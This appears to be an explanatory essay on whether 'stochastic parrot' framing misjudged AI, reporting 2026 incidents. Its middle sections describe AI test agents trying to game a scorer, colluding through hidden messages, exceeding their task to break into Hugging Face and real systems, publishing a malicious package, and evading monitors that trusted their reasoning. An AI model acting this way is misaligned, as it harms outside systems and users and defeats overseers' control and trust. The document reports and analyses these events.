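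Models have also found weaknesses in the mathematics that protects data. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. It also describes a new attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. AES scrambles data in repeated rounds, and researchers attack versions with fewer rounds to find out how large the full cipher's safety margin is. Neither result affected systems in use.

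*Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains that outsiders can easily check the HAWK attack. The attack takes a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone can run the code and see whether it forges a signature. The AES result only makes an attack faster, which is harder to confirm. A computer-checked proof helps, but an expert still has to check that the theorem states the right thing.

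The claim that models could only write phishing messages or copy known attacks held for a time. It fairly described GPT-4 in 2023, but Big Sleep had made it outdated by the end of 2024.

### Bug reports at curl

Stenberg's project, curl, shows how both descriptions of AI could be right within two years. Curl used to pay rewards for reports of security flaws, which attracted people hoping for easy money. Chatbots let them produce long, convincing reports with almost no effort. In the talk *Don't Insert Crazy! On cURL and AI Slop*, Stenberg says these reports described flaws that didn't exist and cited functions the model had made up. A maintainer still had to read and check each one.

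In a May 2025 post that Willison (2025) reproduced, Stenberg announced an instant ban for anyone who sent in such "AI slop" and said that curl had still not received "a single valid security report done with AI help". Later that year the security researcher Joshua Rogers sent him a long list of possible flaws found with AI tools. Elektroniktidningen's *AI slop?* reports that the list led to about 50 genuine bugs, most of them minor.

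Curl ended its bug bounties on 1 February 2026, a decision covered in Hackaday's *The curl project drops bug bounties due to AI slop* (2026). Worthless reports had kept coming, and by then fewer than one in twenty was real. Brockmeier's *Open source security in spite of AI* (2026) describes a conference talk that same month in which Stenberg said AI tools were flooding the project with bad reports and also finding flaws that other tools had missed.

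Then the bad reports almost stopped. In an April post quoted by Willison, Stenberg wrote that the slop had been replaced by a large number of ordinary security reports, "many of them really good". By late May, according to Willison (2026), in *The pressure*, reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate, more than one a day. Ending the rewards may have driven away some of the people who sent junk, so better models may not be the only reason quality improved. But ending the rewards doesn't explain why so many of the new reports were correct.

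How much a scan finds depends on who runs it. After Stenberg was promised access to Mythos, a third party ran the model on curl's code for him and found a single vulnerability, according to heise online's *Mythos finds a security vulnerability in curl*. The result looked modest for a model with such a reputation, but curl's developers had already fixed 200 to 300 bugs with the help of AI and other tools in the preceding eight to ten months, so the easier ones were gone. Yet in June curl fixed 18 more vulnerabilities in one release, including one that was 25 years old, according to Paganini (2026) in *Curl Fixes a 25-Year-Old Bug in Its Largest CVE Release Yet*. The AI security company AISLE had found six of them.

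Curl's maintainers stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July so they could rest. In October, Stenberg (2026) announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* a release that would fix 22 more vulnerabilities, including only the third since 2021 that the project had rated "high". By November, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, roughly a third of all those in its history.

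That month Anthropic's free scanning service sent curl 45 vulnerability reports at once. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers judged five to be vulnerabilities, all minor, and 36 to be ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and the fix suggested in the remaining report would have created the flaw it warned about. So 91% of the reports described real problems, but only 11% described vulnerabilities. Most of these problems would probably never have affected a user.

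Stenberg's remark of May 2025 accurately described curl's inbox for only a few months. His low opinion of AI reports doesn't seem to have harmed curl, because he kept reading them and changed his mind when good ones arrived. He now argues against people who tell him to ignore anything an AI has produced, since a real flaw endangers users no matter who finds it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

AI companies test hacking ability by having agents attack software set up for the purpose. In July 2026 OpenAI was running such a test, ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a program through a specified vulnerability and bring back a secret string, the flag, as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone.

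METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to leave one another messages and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a few days. Some coordinated the work and gave assignments to others. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and broke into its servers through previously unknown flaws.

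The agents that started this had mostly been given tasks that were impossible because the specified vulnerability couldn't be used to break in. They tried to find out how the test was scored so that they could cheat. By then they could already work out the correct flags, but they had read that the scorer would also check whether an agent had used the intended vulnerability, so they tried to get more information from data at Hugging Face. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

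Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but took part anyway. One hesitated over causing unauthorized damage, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO". This resembles prompt injection, except that no human had planted the message. A few agents refused, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical" and left.

No person directed this attack, so the NCSC's May 2025 forecast that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027 has "failed". However, the agency was thinking of hostile hackers, and this attack came from a company's own test. People with a low opinion of language models weren't the only ones surprised. One of the investigators, who all work on AI risk professionally, wrote a post titled *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

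METR's account has limits, most of which it states itself. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the dates they could cover and could remove confidential information from their report. They couldn't run the unreleased model that had done most of the damage. There was too much text for people to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a small part in the attack. Readers on LessWrong, commenting under *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, objected to all of this. They also quoted a footnote where METR says one of its AI analysts had failed to make clear that a deceptive act was deceptive. These limits leave much doubt about how often the agents hid what they were doing, but they matter less for the main events, which OpenAI describes in much the same way.

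### Real targets that Claude called simulated

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic went through 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude had reached the open internet and broken into real systems. In August Anthropic found a fourth, among records the first search had missed. It then searched far more widely and found nothing else as serious. In all four incidents, Claude had been given a hacking exercise and told it was in a simulation with no internet access. That was untrue because the test environment was misconfigured.

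In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful package in the public library from which programmers install most Python software, and fifteen systems installed it. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was similar to the fictional target's.

At first Anthropic treated these incidents mainly as operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly written in its reasoning that the targets were simulated. In September Anthropic withdrew that explanation. Its researchers had shown fresh copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the incident piece by piece, without the preceding text, and the copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. The researchers also re-ran the incident from various points with stronger hints that it was real. Mythos 5 then wrote more about possible harm but mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence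 was unmistakable. Anthropic now describes the problem as biased reasoning combined with recklessness.

A deflationist could explain part of this by pointing out that the prompt set up a fictional exercise, and a system trained to continue text will tend to continue the fiction, much as GPT-3 kept answering Hofstadter's nonsense questions. The copies that saw the evidence without the story read it more accurately, which is consistent with this explanation. But it doesn't account for why Mythos 5 carried on after acknowledging that the harm might be real. Training that rewards finished tasks would explain that better, though Anthropic looked for a single root cause in its training and didn't find one. The deflationary explanation is an inference from the published experiments, and nobody at Anthropic has offered it.

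On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed milder cases. Claude had used a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data without the required permission or payment, and got around limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the effects were minimal and considers these cases much less severe than the earlier four.

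### What the companies had assumed

According to the published reviews, OpenAI had tested its sandbox and wrongly believed that it would hold. It also wrongly assumed that agents would work separately if it gave them no means of communicating, and that an agent with an impossible task would fail harmlessly. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that ExploitGym had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another, 93% came from those 198.

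OpenAI had also left its usual protections off, partly to measure what the models could do without them. Its monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, covered most of the company's own use of coding agents but not these tests. OpenAI estimates that the monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. When OpenAI later ran ExploitGym with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT, attempts to compromise its infrastructure became over 100 times rarer.

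In late May, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent use a message board and reach the internet, but the people who handled an outage in early July did not know how significant this was. An alert about unusual activity on 19 July led OpenAI to the agents, three days after Hugging Face had announced the break-in.

Anthropic had assumed that its partner's test environments were closed to the internet and that its own checks before release would reveal any serious misbehaviour. The checks had not done so, and they had never included a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the rules.

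The "autocomplete" view is not a convincing explanation for these mistakes. OpenAI and Anthropic were running these tests because they suspected that their models were good at hacking. They seem to have overestimated their sandboxes and given too little thought to what a capable agent would do when it couldn't finish its task. A company that thinks of a model as a text predictor might make the same mistakes because it doesn't watch the model closely, but there is no evidence that this happened here, and none of the reviews suggests it.

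Both companies then changed how they work. OpenAI locked away the model responsible, paused some of its training and built more isolated sandboxes. It now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol is trained or tested with tools. After the most severe kind of alert, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI is also training its models to report a broken task or stop safely instead of looking for another way to finish.

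Anthropic also paused some training and moved staff to security work (Axios, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it built a classifier that detects attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. In October it cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, 2026). It also agreed to let METR investigate the four earlier incidents, with access to its staff and to records from outside the dates in question. METR had been calling for independent inquiries into the causes of such behaviour and had documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent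 root cause investigations*.

Newer models behave better in reconstructions of the Mythos 5 incident, but not reliably. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. The newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly in this case, that the environment was simulated, so nobody knows how they would behave in a real one.

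Monitoring has a similar weakness. Anthropic's live monitors reliably catch this kind of behaviour, but a different monitor, which reviews a model's reasoning afterwards, missed it when Anthropic ran that monitor on the original Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 had described its targets as simulated so often that the monitor treated them as simulated too.

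## How the framing affected the perception of risk

Some commentators blame the "autocomplete" view for leading educated people not to worry about capable AI, although the paper that introduced the phrase "stochastic parrot" was itself a warning.

### The harms named in 2021

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked whether language models can be too big. Most of their answer is about who bears the burden of developing the models and who is harmed by them.

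One worry was bias in the training text. OpenAI built GPT-2's training data from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and in a 2016 survey 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. Another large collection excluded every page containing any of about 400 banned words, which removed pornography but also pages written by and for LGBTQ people. Bender and colleagues correctly expected models to repeat the prejudices in such text and even amplify them. Post-training has made open slurs rare, but *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann et al., 2024) found that models still matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs, and that training on human ratings had hidden the prejudice without removing it.

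Bender and colleagues also warned that fluent text misleads people. In 2017 Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" into Hebrew as "attack them". The researchers thought longer fluent passages could hide such errors even better. This warning also proved correct. For example, curl's maintainers had to read invented bug reports.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" recommended collecting only as much text as one can document. Companies instead collected more than they documented, and they still seldom disclose what their models were trained on, which is one reason contamination is so hard to rule out.

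The environmental warning was right that energy use would grow, but it relied on a bad estimate of emissions. Bender and colleagues quoted an estimate that one training procedure had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, about as much as an average person causes in 57 years. Using Google's own records, Patterson and colleagues (2021) put the figure 88 times lower, at roughly three tonnes. But Bender and colleagues also pointed out that running a model can use far more energy than training it. The International Energy Agency estimates that data centres of all kinds used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, and expects their consumption to more than double by 2030, with AI as the main cause.

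The last worry was text that nobody is accountable for. In 2024 Air Canada argued before a Canadian tribunal that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its wrong advice about a refund. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay. So the law can hold a company responsible for text it publishes, but this doesn't help when a stranger posts text anonymously.

These warnings apply even to competent models, and some probably become more serious as models improve, because people check a reliable system less often. Another concern did depend on what models could do. Bender and colleagues doubted that work on large language models was bringing researchers closer to general systems for understanding language, and asked whether the field had been "led down the garden path". If "understanding" means the ability to do things with language, that doubt now looks mistaken.

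Nearly all the harms on the list come from text that somebody reads and believes, or from a decision that an institution makes with a model's help. The list doesn't include software that breaks into a server because its task is impossible. Such agents hardly existed in 2021, so the omission was reasonable, but it left readers with the impression that a language model is dangerous only because people misunderstand or misuse it.

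### The pause letter

In March 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks, published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training more powerful systems for six months. Over 1,100 people, including Elon Musk, had signed by the time Fortune (2023) covered it. The letter cited the parrots paper in support, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

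The paper's authors objected at once. Bender wrote on Twitter that the letter fed the hype about AI while claiming to point out its dangers. Margaret Mitchell told Reuters that it was unclear what counted as "more powerful than GPT4", and that ignoring present harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have". On 31 March all four published a joint reply, *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, through DAIR, the research institute that Timnit Gebru founded after Google fired her. The statement's summary attributes the harm to "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes them as agreeing with several of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media. But they thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these, and that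 the letter drew attention to "imagined 'powerful digital minds' with 'human-competitive intelligence'".

Part of this was a dispute over whether regulators in 2023 should have attended first to bias and labour practices, which the abilities of later models cannot settle. But the word "imagined" is also a claim about ability. It was defensible for GPT-4, which OpenAI itself had judged no better than existing tools at exploiting software flaws. It does not fit models that find unknown vulnerabilities and prove open conjectures, so the claim that "human-competitive intelligence" was imaginary is rated "held for a time". The question of whether those models are "minds" is rated "not a prediction".

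A second argument was about motives. TIME's profile *Margaret Mitchell* attributes to her the view that talk of AI ending the world helps the companies that sell it. In November 2026, Duran (2026) raised the same suspicion in *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)*, introducing an interview with Gebru by asking whether the "apocalyptic storyline" was a marketing scheme to seize resources and power. Companies do have a motive to make their products sound powerful, which is a reason to check the claim. But the motive doesn't show that the claim is false, because a company can also profit from a true warning.

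### Harper's essay and its critic

Tyler Austin Harper's June 2025 essay in *The Atlantic*, *What Happens When People Don't Understand How AI Works*, played down the intelligence of chatbots in order to warn people about them. Harper worried mainly about people who trusted chatbots too much. Some had taken them for friends or therapists, and a few had developed delusions in long conversations with them. He argued that language models produce text by guessing which word is likely to come next, and that they are not smart in any recognizably human sense. He hoped that people who understood what the models are would be spared the worst of these harms.

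In a rebuttal in The Argument, Kelsey Piper called the autocomplete claim "highbrow misinformation". Piper took the term from Joseph Heath, who had used it for claims about climate change that are rarely false as worded but mislead educated readers. Piper argued that the autocomplete claim, if true, would justify dismissing both Silicon Valley's promises and the warnings of people who fear that AI might act against human interests. Piper thought journalists like to print the claim for that reason, and that it leaves their readers less able to understand what is happening.

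Piper is right that Harper's description leaves out most of what developers do after pretraining. The claim about readers needs different evidence, and Piper offers only personal impressions, for instance that socialists mostly regard AI as hype unless their jobs involve data analysis. Piper also doesn't discuss Harper's worry about lonely or deluded users, which doesn't depend on whether Claude can fix a video game. A reader who shared Piper's frustration complained that people also make the opposite error, treating the failure of the parrot thesis as proof that superintelligence is five or ten years away.

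Someone can doubt the more dramatic forecasts without calling the models autocomplete. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. They distinguish three stages: inventing a method, building useful products, and getting hospitals, firms and governments to adopt them. The last two have their own limits on speed, so AI could improve quickly while its effects arrive slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to keep control of capable systems by familiar means such as monitoring, restricted access and fail-safes.

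This position allows for better test scores, so they can't refute it, but failures of control can count against it. The break-in at Hugging Face is evidence of that kind, although Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that OpenAI had not applied its usual safeguards to that test. Their argument should be judged separately from the "stochastic parrot" argument. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* should be too. It traces today's debate to the science fiction of the 1990s and calls it a scandal that the old dream of a "Singularity" still shapes that debate.

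### A quarrel among the critics

By early 2026 some people on the political left were blaming the autocomplete view for their own side's weakness. In Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI*, Dan Kagan-Kans argued that this view was deeply embedded in left-wing discussion and that Bender was probably most responsible. He allowed that it was "maybe a defensible position" in 2023, when chatbots were more like toys than tools. In *The Critics are Right*, the progressive writer Catherine Bracy took up his warning that talk of "fancy autocomplete" leaves the subject to a populist right that takes AI seriously.

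In *Stochastic Flocks and the Critical Problem of 'Useful' AI* (2026), the artist and researcher Eryk Salvaggio tried to defend the critics without denying that the models had improved. He wrote that the parrot frame "holds" but that agents stack many parrots into a flock. His objections assume that these agents can do things. An agent might write a budgeting program that works for a single man but leads a single mother into overdraft fees, because it contains a number nobody thought to change. A small town might use an agent to schedule rubbish collection and learn too late that the requests go to a file the program deletes every night.

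In Cybernetic Forests, he gave one reason he later backed away from the parrot metaphor for agents. When he defended it to a room of AI developers in San Francisco, he realized that people often stop listening once they hear the phrase. Bender replied that the metaphor's notoriety was "not unrelated to misogyny" and asked him to use his privilege "rather than abandoning the field". He agreed about the misogyny. When she then read his essay on flocks, she objected to its opening words, "AI technology is advancing", and asked which systems he meant and how he was measuring the advance. She suspected he was implying that models could do something she and her co-authors had denied, and asked, "what do you think they can do?"

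Salvaggio answered that the models generate text, code and images, which sometimes give people what they asked for. In his view, expert criticism had never depended on the models being useless. This is true of the harms listed in 2021, but less true of Bender's recent work. In the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) treats talk of models' "capabilities" as extrapolation from finite tests, and suggests that what people call reasoning may only be a mismatch between what a system does and how its testers interpret it. This is a fair caution about benchmarks, but it has little force against a proof that a computer has checked line by line, because the proof is valid however one interprets the process that produced it.

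By October, Salvaggio was having trouble with the original passage. In *🎯🦜*, Salvaggio (2026) found it hardest to accept the claim that a model's text is not grounded in any model of the reader's state of mind, because training on human ratings adjusts the text to an imagined reader. He still held that a model has no intent of its own. In *Contra Literacy-Laundering*, Ray and Guest (2026) rejected both dismissing models as parrots and softening criticism as they improve. They asked instead what kind of work the models do and who is worse off for it. On that question, critics can agree that a model works and still oppose its use.

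### Reactions to the break-ins

After the incidents of summer 2026, many people described agents in mechanical terms and still took them seriously. In *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (22 July 2026), Stokel-Walker quoted the security specialist Alan Woodward, who rejected the word "rogue". "It was asked to do something, and it did it," Woodward said, adding that its way out was to cheat. METR later reported that many agents had written that the attack was outside their task, so "asked to do something" now looks too simple. But Woodward was objecting to the idea that the agent had rebelled, and the article still treated the event as a sign of how hard such systems are to contain.

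In August the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published a popular account that described the incident as the rise and fall of secret "AI civilizations". The neuroscientist Anil Seth called the account's humanlike language dangerously misleading, and *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account* (Marcus, 2026) endorsed his criticism. But Seth also said that the agents had done "unexpectedly bad things" and that companies must massively improve their testing and sandboxes.

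Others moved further, including Futrelle (2026), whose *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, in the left-wing magazine *The Nation*, compared the disclosures to cockroaches, since one sighting usually means an infestation. He noted that agents cannot feel excitement but "certainly can act as though they do". The disclosures he listed include an incident at Meta and a raid by OpenAI agents on RubyGems, a repository of shared code. The researchers who uncovered the raid said that agents had uploaded some 2,000 malicious packages, while OpenAI called the agents' actions "benign". Futrelle reported that after an Anthropic researcher publicly resigned over the danger, there were new demands in Washington for regulation.

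In October the journalist Eoin Higgins took the other side in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* (2026), blaming the panic on people who uncritically accept the industry's stories about powerful agents. He wrote that the agents had not been "cheating" or "hacking", but were poorly restricted and followed a logical path to an outside server. His description changes the tone more than the risk. Security engineers worry about exactly this kind of escape from a badly built sandbox, and an agent can do damage without malice.

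### What the public believes

These writers mostly assume that the autocomplete description reached the public, but polling suggests that it reached only a minority. In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, asked about 2,300 adults what ChatGPT does when someone asks it a question. Some 45% thought that it looks up an exact answer in a database, and 21% that it follows a script of prewritten responses. So at most about a third chose the correct answer, that it predicts words. The database description also plays down what ChatGPT does, but it gives people a reason to trust the answers. People who believe it would benefit from hearing that ChatGPT predicts likely words.

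Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Tools to Thieves*, asked a nationally representative American sample for metaphors for AI and collected over 12,000 responses in 12 months. They used a language model to score how humanlike, warm and competent each metaphor made AI seem. Over the year, human-likeness scores rose by 34% and warmth scores by 41%. If the parrot metaphor was keeping the public from seeing AI as a warm companion, its effect was weakening. Together, the metaphors and scores explained 21% of the variation in people's trust in AI and 18% of the variation in their willingness to use it. But the study can't show whether a metaphor changes trust, because people who already trust AI may choose friendlier ones.

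Only experiments that assign descriptions at random can separate the two. The most relevant one comes from Bender's own side of the debate. Bender and Inie (2026), in *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, advise writers to describe what a system is for, to treat people and not software as the ones who act, and to avoid metaphors of thinking. Two years earlier, Nanna Inie, Bender and two colleagues tested whether such wording affects trust by showing 954 people descriptions of fictional AI products, written in either humanlike or mechanical language. Overall, people were no more likely to trust the products described in humanlike terms. The kind of product seemed to matter more, and age was the only personal characteristic linked to a preference for one style.

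Other experiments have found that the way a system is described can change how people judge it. Langer and colleagues (2022) ran two studies, with 397 and 622 participants, in which they called the same decision-making system an "algorithm", "artificial intelligence" or a "computer program", among other terms. The term affected how complex people thought the system was and how much they trusted it. Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) told each of 310 people that a mental health chatbot was caring, manipulative or without motives before they talked to it. Those who came to see it as caring rated the same chatbot as more trustworthy and effective. These studies varied a label or a supposed motive, and none tested the description "it only predicts the next word".

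### Two hypotheses about one description

Critics of the framing think it lowered concern about capable systems, and its defenders think it protected people from trusting chatbots too much. Both could be right, because someone who believes that a model has little ability has less reason to rely on its medical advice and less reason to fear that it will break out of a sandbox. To test both effects, researchers would have to give people different descriptions of a model at random, then measure how often they accept a wrong answer and how seriously they take a report of an escaped agent. The experiments above measured trust or general impressions, mostly from people's own ratings, and none measured concern about loss of control.

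National trends give the first hypothesis little support. The Pew Research Center regularly asks American adults whether the growing use of AI makes them more concerned than excited. The share who say "more concerned" was 37% in 2021 and 38% in late 2022, then rose to 52% in August 2023 and was still 50% in June 2025. Concern jumped while "stochastic parrot" was becoming famous. It might have jumped further without the phrase, and Pew's question covers worries about jobs and privacy as well as runaway agents, so the trend rules out only a large effect on the public's general unease. The framing could still have affected academics and journalists, who are too few to shift a national poll and are the people Piper and Kagan-Kans had in mind.

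People can accept the description without being complacent about the risks. In *Notes on a World with Generative AI* (2025), the labour economist Askitas calls language models statistical mirrors and titles one section "An Autoregressive Parrot", but also expects them to disrupt white-collar work and damage the junior jobs in which people become experts. Askitas thinks that people overestimate what the models are and underestimate what they change. Ed Zitron started from a similar description and concluded that the models had nearly peaked. He and Askitas differ on a further premise, that a simple mechanism can't have large effects.

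The protective hypothesis has a plausible mechanism but weak direct evidence, and overstating the warning may undermine its protective effect. The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’* reports a lecture in which Bender said that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared it to a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers. A student who then asks a chatbot fifty easy questions will probably get nearly fifty right answers, and may conclude that the warning was entirely wrong. "It is usually right, and you can't tell from its tone when it isn't" is a less memorable warning, but it would be consistent with the student's results.

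The only evidence about policymakers is commentary. Kagan-Kans and Bracy argue that the framing reduced the left's influence over AI policy, and Futrelle argues that the incidents left no excuse for denial. None of them measures what legislators believed about language models or whether those beliefs changed any votes.
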